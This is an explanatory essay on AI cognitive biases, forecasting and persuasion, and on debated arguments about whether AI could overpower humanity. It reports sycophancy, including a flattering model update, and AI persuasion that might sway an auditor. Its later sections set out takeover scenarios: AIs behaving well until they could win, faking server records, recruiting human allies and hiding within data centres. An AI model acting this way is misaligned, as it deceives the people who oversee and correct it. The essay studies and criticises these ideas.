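Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal harm caused by acting. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 people. Some questions set self-interest against the good of others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing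 nothing.

The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend is ready to kill it to end its suffering. In the first version the friend will act only if the driver says to, and in the second the friend will act unless the driver objects. A model that recommends doing nothing both times leaves the deer alive in one version and dead in the other. Eight models did this in 6% to 55% of pairs. Larger models did it less often, and the rate for Llama 3.1 fell from 49% at 8 billion weights to 11% at 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it recommended acting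 in both versions in 23% of pairs, which is just as inconsistent.

These rates are higher than a typical user would see, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas likely to reveal the bias. The average rate was 30% in the selected set but about 17% in random samples from their full collection. But similar biases appear in practical advice. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which models' biases in clinical recommendations were in many cases larger than practising doctors'.

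### Learning from human text and human approval

In pretraining, the main stage of its training, a language model's predictions score best on average when its probabilities match how often each continuation of a text occurs. If 72% of writers chose the safe option after one wording of a problem and 22% after the other, an ideal predictor would give those same probabilities and so reproduce the human framing effect.

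Developers then tune the model to give answers that people like. In one common method, human ratings of pairs of answers train a reward score, and the model learns to give high-scoring answers while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to the original model. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the ideal result of this tuning multiplies the model's odds of giving A by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

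Suppose the model starts out equally likely to agree or disagree with a user, raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, and β is 0.1. The odds of agreeing become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model agrees about 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this, but the formula shows how a model could end up more biased than the people who rated it.

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *FramingQA* (2026) distinguishes it from framing. A sycophantic model responds to the user's opinions, tone or objections, whereas a framing error starts from a false assumption in the question. In 2025, Fanous and colleagues tested three chatbots on mathematics and medical questions by arguing against their answers. The chatbots changed their answers in 58% of cases. In about 44% the new answer was correct, which is hardly a fault, but in 15% it was wrong. Sycophancy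 is perhaps the closest machine equivalent of Sotala's socially useful beliefs, since training can reward a false answer for pleasing someone.

Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or tuning matters more. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version with pretraining alone and the version tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither.

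Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, and tuned each on its own tuning data and on the other's. They measured 32 biases and grouped the results by similarity. Sorting by pretrained model scored 0.104 and sorting by tuning data scored 0.028, on a scale where 0 means no clear grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups. Pretraining therefore affected the biases more than tuning did, although even the groups based on pretrained model were loose.

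The two findings are compatible, because Itzhak and colleagues compared whole patterns of bias, while Cheung and colleagues looked at two particular biases. Tuning could also change a single bias a great deal. On a measure of how far a believable conclusion affects a model's judgement of a valid argument, the original tuning moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most versions kept the direction of their pretrained model. These were small, older models, so the balance between pretraining and tuning may be different in current ones.

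### Is a model easier to correct than a person?

Someone who has just answered a question will remember it when asked the opposite, but a new instance of a model won't, so a researcher can put both versions of a question to thousands of instances. Suppose 70% of them say yes to "do you approve?" and 50% say yes to "do you oppose?", which implies 50% approval. If the bias towards "yes" is equally strong in both cases, averaging the two approval figures cancels it and gives 60%.

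*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used 1.35 million trials on ten recent models to separate the causes of this inconsistency. A model may favour the word "no", the option printed last, or one kind of verdict whatever its label. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased when the options were "yes" and "no", but with neutral labels such as A and B, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

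Every configuration Huang tested had at least one such bias, though the biases were all small in Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting. The trials covered only 20 dilemmas, so the results are precise for those but less certain for others.

Finding a bias in a model is easier than removing it. Lee and colleagues tried four prompts to reduce omission bias. Asking the model to reason step by step or to state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias on average, but asking it to argue against its first answer or to imagine the reversed situation made it worse. Kraishan found that telling models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five scenarios tested, though five are too few to be sure. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* describes tests of 18 methods for correcting biases and false statements. None worked in all cases, and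 some made models less reliable in other ways.

A developer who finds a good correction can give it to every copy of an AI at once, but a fault can spread just as quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, then withdrew it within days. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

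Corrections may also fail when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 5 had the strongest pull towards "yes" of any model that Huang tested, whereas its predecessor favoured "no". A fixed adjustment that helped the old model would have made the new one's bias worse. Changing the question is probably safer than adjusting the answers. When Huang let models state decisions in free text and had other models classify them, the results agreed well with separate numerical ratings.

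### Forecasting as a test of judgement

Nobody knows the answers to forecasting questions in advance, so a model can't have memorised them. Forecasts can also reveal overconfidence. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, penalises a forecast by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% gets an average penalty of 0.21, while an overconfident forecast of 90% gets 0.25.

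Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems matched superforecasters, the people with the best records, on its own set of questions.

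One reason for this success is speed, which supports Sotala's argument about limited computation. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company, Preseen, writes that a model can do a week of human research in half an hour. It can therefore base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies, where a person would need to use judgement. But the models are still sometimes overconfident or misuse probabilities, and the forecaster compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. The winner among hundreds of entrants is usually lucky as well as skilled.

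Developers can also rerun a system on past events with its memory wiped, to see which instructions would have worked best. People can't forget an outcome in this way. The test is fair only if the model's training data stops before the event, because otherwise the data may include the outcome.

Choosing between plans requires a different kind of forecast, one that predicts what would happen if someone took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still thought them weaker than top superforecasters. The Metaculus Cup is therefore good evidence about prediction, but weaker evidence that an AI would choose better policies.

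### Can an AI exploit human biases?

Sotala suggested that a mind immune to human biases might exploit ours, though an AI may not need to be immune to do so. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on British policy issues in written conversations. They measured the strangers' agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and compared the change with that from a chat unrelated to politics.

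| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

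The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only 12 when limited. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell which persuaders were inaccurate. They may have taken a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, a shortcut of the kind Sotala describes. The researchers couldn't rule out other explanations, such as that more arguments made it likelier that one would suit the listener.

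In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But a brief effect is enough if the AI has to persuade someone only once, such as an auditor deciding whether to approve it.

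### Tireless, but not free of errors

Someone who has marked 200 essays may read the next one less carefully. Every new instance of a language model starts from the same weights, so it marks the ten-thousandth essay just as it would have marked the first. It doesn't need rest or variety. Boredom can be useful, though, because it pushes people to abandon an approach that isn't working. An agent with nothing similar may repeat a failing command until its budget runs out, unless a developer has set a limit.

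Within a single long task, a model can get worse for a different reason. Its mistakes stay in its context, and it has learned to continue text consistently. Sinha and colleagues showed this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that required only looking up numbers and keeping a running total. When they put more wrong answers into the record of earlier steps, models made more mistakes on later ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

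Even a modest effect of this kind adds up. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, it makes one mistake in 100 steps on average. If the rate rises to 5% after the first mistake, the average is about 2.5.

A developer can stop the build-up by handing the work to a new instance with a short set of notes. Sotala cites a similar idea from Carl Shulman, which is to replace a tired upload with a copy saved while it was rested. Unlike the saved copy, though, the notes may pass on a mistake made earlier in the work.

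Published time horizons don't seem to fit a pattern of growing fatigue. If Claude Opus 4.5 had the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of work, METR's first estimate of its 50% horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes, would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. If the risk grew during a task, the 80% horizon would be longer. METR's actual estimate was 27 minutes, so the model's failures probably depend more on which task it gets than on how long it has been working.

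## Do the advantages outweigh what humans keep?

An AI could be faster than people, easier to copy and never tired, and still lose to them if they had something it needed. People seem to keep four advantages: they learn from few examples, they go on learning throughout their working lives, they are good with their hands, and they control the money, the law and the machines that AI runs on.

### Learning from little

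A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million words in twenty years, or roughly 200 million tokens. A language model trained on 20 trillion tokens has processed about 100,000 times as much text. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since people also learn from what they see and touch, and the model covers more subjects than any person does.

People also learn unfamiliar games quickly, which is what ARC-AGI-3 tests. But leading models went from almost nothing to well over half marks on it over six months in 2026, so any advantage people still have on this test is disappearing fast.

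Needing many examples is also less of a handicap for a system with many copies. Suppose an insurance clerk can recognise a new kind of fraud after ten cases, but a model needs 10,000. At one case a day, the clerk learns in ten days. An insurer running 10,000 instances of the model, each handling one case a day, has enough examples after the first day and can then train the model and update every instance. But nobody can collect 10,000 examples of a world financial crisis, so people keep more of their advantage where events are rare.

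Humans still have a clearer advantage in lasting learning. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and most agents rely on written notes instead. An agent that writes 5,000 tokens of lessons each working day will have 1.25 million after 250 days, too many for a million-token context window. It then has to search or shorten its notes, and may miss a relevant one. Better design could close the gap, since the *Hyperagents* system built itself a lasting memory.

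### Work in the physical world

The rapid gains of 2025 and 2026 described so far were all in work that a system can do through a computer. They are not evidence that a machine can rewire an old house or calm a frightened patient while taking blood.

A machine doesn't always need human dexterity, though. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives the example of warehouse robots, which may navigate worse than people but manage because someone has put white lines or barcodes on the floor. This works in buildings that a company controls, but it would be much harder in a stranger's kitchen.

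An AI could also use existing equipment. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a future model that has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He adds that the response time of the physical world may limit it. If a laboratory can run five experiments a day, a model that designs 800 still gets only five results a day. Choosing which five to run helps a great deal if the model can tell which are the most promising.

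### Money, law and the off switch

Control of institutions may be the most important thing people keep, and it doesn't require special talent. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state. Many understood little about economics or engineering but caused enormous harm because they controlled budgets, officials and police.

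The paper relates an agent's impact to its intelligence I, its knowledge K and its control C. A simple formula with the properties it describes is

impact = IKC + KC + C

An agent with no control has no impact, however intelligent it is. A person who scores 1 on intelligence, knowledge and control has an impact of 3. An AI with a hundred times the person's intelligence, the same knowledge and a hundredth of the control has an impact of only 1.02.

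A weakness of this comparison is that it treats control as fixed, when an intelligent agent may be able to gain more control by earning money, persuading people or finding security flaws. A company legally owns whatever its AI earns, which is some obstacle, but Sotala suggested that an AGI might set up a front company and act through it.

People can also give control away without noticing. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), one always has to ask who is in control and at what level. A bank clerk may have no say over loans that an algorithm approves, but the bank's directors can still replace it and a regulator can close the bank. On this view, people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and this has long been possible.

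Anthropic, for example, can stop its agents, but other software does most of the checking, so people see very little of what the agents do.

### Are companies already superhuman?

Companies routinely design and build airliners, which no individual could do. This supports Bach's objection that superhuman agents already exist. If he is right, we could expect to live with AGI much as we live with large firms.

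Sotala's main reply was that organisations can't speed up their members' thinking. To see how much this matters, suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of an AI at ten times human speed, so that together they can do 10,000 times as much work as one person. If 5% of a project can't be sped up or divided, Amdahl's law limits the gain on that project to 20-fold. The same copies running at human speed would come close to that limit, so the extra speed adds almost nothing.

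Now suppose that most of that 5% is thinking. One mind has to work through 4% of the project in order, because each decision depends on the last, and the other 1% is waiting for something outside, such as concrete setting. A faster mind would finish the thinking sooner, but adding copies of it wouldn't help.

| Workforce | Gain if 5% is fixed | Gain if 4% is sequential thinking and 1% is waiting |
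|---|---|---|
| 1,000 workers at human speed | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| One worker at ten times human speed | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 workers at ten times human speed | 20.0 | 70.9 |

A company that hires 1,000 people can get only the 19.6-fold gain. Combining copies and speed raises the gain to 71-fold, because each removes a delay that the other can't. So Sotala's reply is right for projects with long chains of thought, while Bach's view is closer to the truth for projects that mostly wait on the outside world.

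Neither limit applies to work made up of separate tasks. When 10,000 unrelated customers need answers, the same workforce can do the full 10,000 times as much work as one person. A fraudster with 10,000 potential victims would benefit in the same way.

Large organisations can also lose sight of their purpose, as Sotala pointed out. If each of six layers of management passes on 95% of what its superiors intended, only about 74% reaches the bottom. Peer review can correct some individual errors, but working in groups creates new ones, such as groupthink. Copies with a shared goal might avoid office politics, though in the experiments, groups of agents also lost information and wasted effort on messages.

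Companies and governments will use AI too, and Anthropic already has 30,000 AI agents. Comparing AI with organisations that have none is therefore less useful than comparing AI that works for people with AI that works against them, when each side can buy similar hardware.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes Robin Hanson, who thinks intelligence comes from many good mental modules, so there is "no one place to improve it". He can't see how one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. In his view, innovation would remain spread over many organisations that can watch and copy one another.

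Competition could still weaken human control in all of them. Suppose the 1% of waiting time in the project above is for a manager's approval. A company that keeps this step works 71 times as fast as one person, but a rival that drops it works 244 times as fast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a similar process, in which those that prioritise gaining power take influence from the rest. Such competition could end badly even if every system did what its owner wanted.

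### From advantages to catastrophe

In a post for the IEET on Sotala's paper, John Danaher set out how such advantages could lead to disaster. If something vastly more powerful than us had goals that undermined ours, doom would probably follow. Any AI more intelligent than people would probably be that powerful and would probably have such goals. The Decisive Advantage Thesis supports the claim about power. Danaher notes that without a decisive advantage, a hostile AI would be no more worrying than a hostile person.

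Each "probably" makes the conclusion less certain. If each of the three claims has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 34%. Doom is then less likely than not, though few people would accept a one-in-three risk of it.

The phrase "vastly more powerful" also combines what an AI can do with what it has access to. This longer version of the argument separates the two and splits the claim about goals.

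| Premise | What it concerns | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People build AI that can do most of what a skilled person does through a computer | Capability | Current systems learn poorly on the job |
| With enough resources, such systems could together overpower humanity | Capability | Physical steps and scarce chips slow them down |
| Many of them have goals that conflict with ours | Goals | Developers try to choose and test the goals |
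| They would rather cooperate with one another than with their owners | Goals | Copies may serve rival owners |
| They get the money, machines or weapons they need | Opportunity | People own and guard these |
| People fail to stop them in time | Opportunity | Failed attempts would give a warning |

Danaher found the link between the advantages and doom "a little sketchy" because most of Sotala's list supports the premises about capability, while doom also requires the advantages to be of the right kind. He questioned perfect cooperation in particular, since some self-interest might be useful to any superintelligent machine.

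### Could human-level AI be enough?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs wouldn't need to be smarter than humans to defeat us. He supposed that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The computing used to train it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware until there were billions of them.

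The figures look high compared with current systems. The computing used to train Grok 4 could run about 1.6 million copies of the model in the earlier example for a year, which is a two-hundredth of Karnofsky's number, and those copies can't do everything a remote worker can. His scenario needs much larger training runs and more capable systems, though he was writing about 2036.

Karnofsky deliberately left out why AIs would attack. He asked readers to imagine that people "for some weird reason" kept building systems that worked together to overthrow humanity. So his argument, if it succeeds, shows that such an attack could work, but not that one is likely. He thinks this is enough reason to worry, since very few things could defeat all of humanity if they were turned against it.

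Others do base their arguments on an AI's goals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes 14 chains to 12 speakers who said a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. In these chains, the AI seeks resources and its own survival as a means to its goals, and most possible goals leave no place for people.

The last step is the weak one. Most possible goals may be bad for us, but training doesn't select goals at random, just as builders don't lay bricks at random. The risk depends on how often training produces a goal that its developers didn't intend, and we can't learn that by counting possible goals.

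In another six chains, four speakers inferred uncontrollable AI directly from a gap in intelligence. A gap alone isn't enough, because an AI that wanted to remain under control could be far more intelligent than its owners without harming them.

The argument about means is better. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, many authors hold that more power, more resources and a better chance of survival would help an AI with almost any goal. An AI that wanted only to prove theorems could prove more of them with a second data centre. But a reason to want more power isn't always decisive. If the AI's goals also included obeying the law or finishing a small job cheaply, seizing a data centre would conflict with them.

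### Could people pull the plug?

Humans could try to stop a hostile AI by switching off its servers. However, Karnofsky expects that the AIs would behave well until they had a good chance of winning, as rebels often do. Meanwhile, they could recruit human allies through threats or honest offers, and those allies could rent property in their own names. The AIs could also fake their records so that a company's servers appeared to be working for the company. Karnofsky thinks a "relatively modest" amount of property safe from shutdown might house a huge population of AIs.

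On his figures, such a population would be hard to hide. An H100 can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, enough to run ten copies. A hundred million copies would need 10 million H100s, about seven times the projected capacity of Colossus 2, and would draw 7 gigawatts. A hundred thousand copies would need only 10,000 H100s and 7 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply. It is therefore easier to imagine a large population hidden within its owner's business than in a secret headquarters.

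If many companies and governments had their own AIs, they might keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs had more in common with one another than with their owners. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with that of people. His reply assumes that the AIs would cooperate with one another, and there is little evidence on whether they would. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but that doesn't mean they would take the same side.

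He also doubts that people would act on warning signs in time, because rebels can go from peace to fighting very quickly. But while most people don't know in advance who will join a revolt, developers can run the same model thousands of times in staged situations and see how often it misbehaves. A model that could recognise these tests might behave well in them, so they are most useful before models become good at recognising them.

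### Would progress slow down first?

Many versions of the argument assume that AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt this: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, one slow stage can hold up the rest, machines run into physical limits, and intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.

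Thorstad has strong evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 2014, the research needed to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years grew 18-fold. Thorstad accepts that artificial researchers could have better memory and learn faster than people, but says this doesn't help, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking.

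This is a good reason to expect harder problems, but not necessarily slower progress. Those 43 years contained about 21 doublings, so each took about 14% more research than the one before. If AIs did all the research and each doubling of hardware also doubled their output, the next doubling would take 57% as long as the last. Progress would accelerate if each doubling of hardware raised their output by more than 14%. Thorstad's case therefore relies on his other objections, especially that better hardware adds little intelligence and that some stages, such as building factories, won't speed up.

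According to Brundage, Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that a technology's funding is strongly related to how fast it improves. If that holds for AI, suddenly adding researchers might speed up progress less than Bostrom's equation suggests.

Thorstad's evidence that intelligence lags behind hardware is that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. For chess, however, the rating scale hides part of the gain. The Elo system gives player A, with rating R_A, an expected score against player B of

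1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Every 400 points added to A's rating multiplies the ratio of A's expected score to B's by ten, so a steady rise in rating increases this ratio exponentially. By contrast, a weather forecast that reaches one day further ahead has improved by only that one day.

Thorstad also considers arguments that don't need an intelligence explosion, and mentions the report by Ajeya Cotra from which Karnofsky took his estimates. If AI improves slowly, rivals and governments have more time to respond. If AI isn't overwhelmingly powerful, someone has to explain how it could destroy humanity. Even a deliberate attempt to do so with every existing nuclear weapon would probably fail. And if the danger is far off, safety work on today's systems may not apply to later ones.

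Karnofsky has part of an answer, since hundreds of millions of skilled AI workers could do far more than a few hackers. But he gives only examples of how they might win, and Thorstad reasonably asks for a detailed account of how they would take control of weapons, factories and armies.

### Do small advantages matter?

Ramez Naam applies his point about hard problems to designing minds. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as those makers. The new AI would be about 70% as intelligent as the one that designed it.

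Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could do better by copying itself, which takes few resources and produces an equally intelligent mind. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing, although a successful AI could earn money to buy more.

The larger dispute is about how much a small gain in ability matters. As Branwen sets it out, Naam argues that the best agent solves only slightly bigger problems and earns slightly bigger rewards, so it has little long-term effect. But in a contest, the prize often goes to whoever is slightly better. Branwen compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882. Komodo's expected score would be 0.94 per game. If it won 94% of games and none were drawn, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

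Small advantages count for more than usual in chess, because it has no dice or hidden cards and neither player can change the rules. Where luck matters more, a slightly better planner wins only slightly more often. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested that machines might hit the same "wall" of growing complexity that limits human intelligence. According to Brundage, Bengio thought we might then have computers as smart as people but with quicker access to knowledge. Those computers could still be copied, so the wall would limit how capable each computer was, while the number of them would depend on the supply of chips.

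Branwen also compares animals by their number of neurons. A house mouse has about 71 million, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. A cat doesn't seem eleven times as clever as a mouse, so each extra neuron probably adds less than the last. People nevertheless changed the whole planet, which shows that diminishing returns can still lead to enormous power. But people had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before they had writing, engines or states, so brain size alone can't explain when they became so powerful.

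### Power without superintelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose work on AI as "normal technology" Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, object that the term "superintelligence" confuses capability with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people have gained power mainly through technology, and that AI could give them more. They expect people and organisations to remain in control, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

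On this view, the advantages Sotala describes would make AI a better tool and so make its owners more powerful. A company with a thousand fast copies of an AI would gain power, but the copies would have only the power the company let them use. This view fits current law, and it explains why a chess program that beats every grandmaster has never been a danger to anyone.

The view is less secure as a forecast. According to *AI is not normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually and wrongly infer that it resembles earlier technologies. Effects could be gradual at first and then accelerate. A contributor to the discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* adds that when engines replaced muscle, people could turn to work that needed brains, and asks what they would turn to if machines replaced brain power too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people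 would supervise AI, but this assumes that people will be able to follow what it does.

A response published by O'Reilly accepts much of their view, including that companies will adopt AI slowly because rebuilding a factory takes time. It dismisses the apocalyptic risks as closer to science fiction, but raises a concern about scale, because AI can do more things, and do them faster, than was ever possible before. A biased system could treat millions of applicants unfairly before anyone noticed, compared with hundreds for a single biased employee.

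At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human supervision didn't keep up as AI did more of the work, which makes Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast look weaker. People reviewed a smaller share of the code changes as the number of changes grew. The managers had power over the AI throughout, and could have hired more reviewers or slowed the work down. Instead, they used that power to let the AI check more of its own work.
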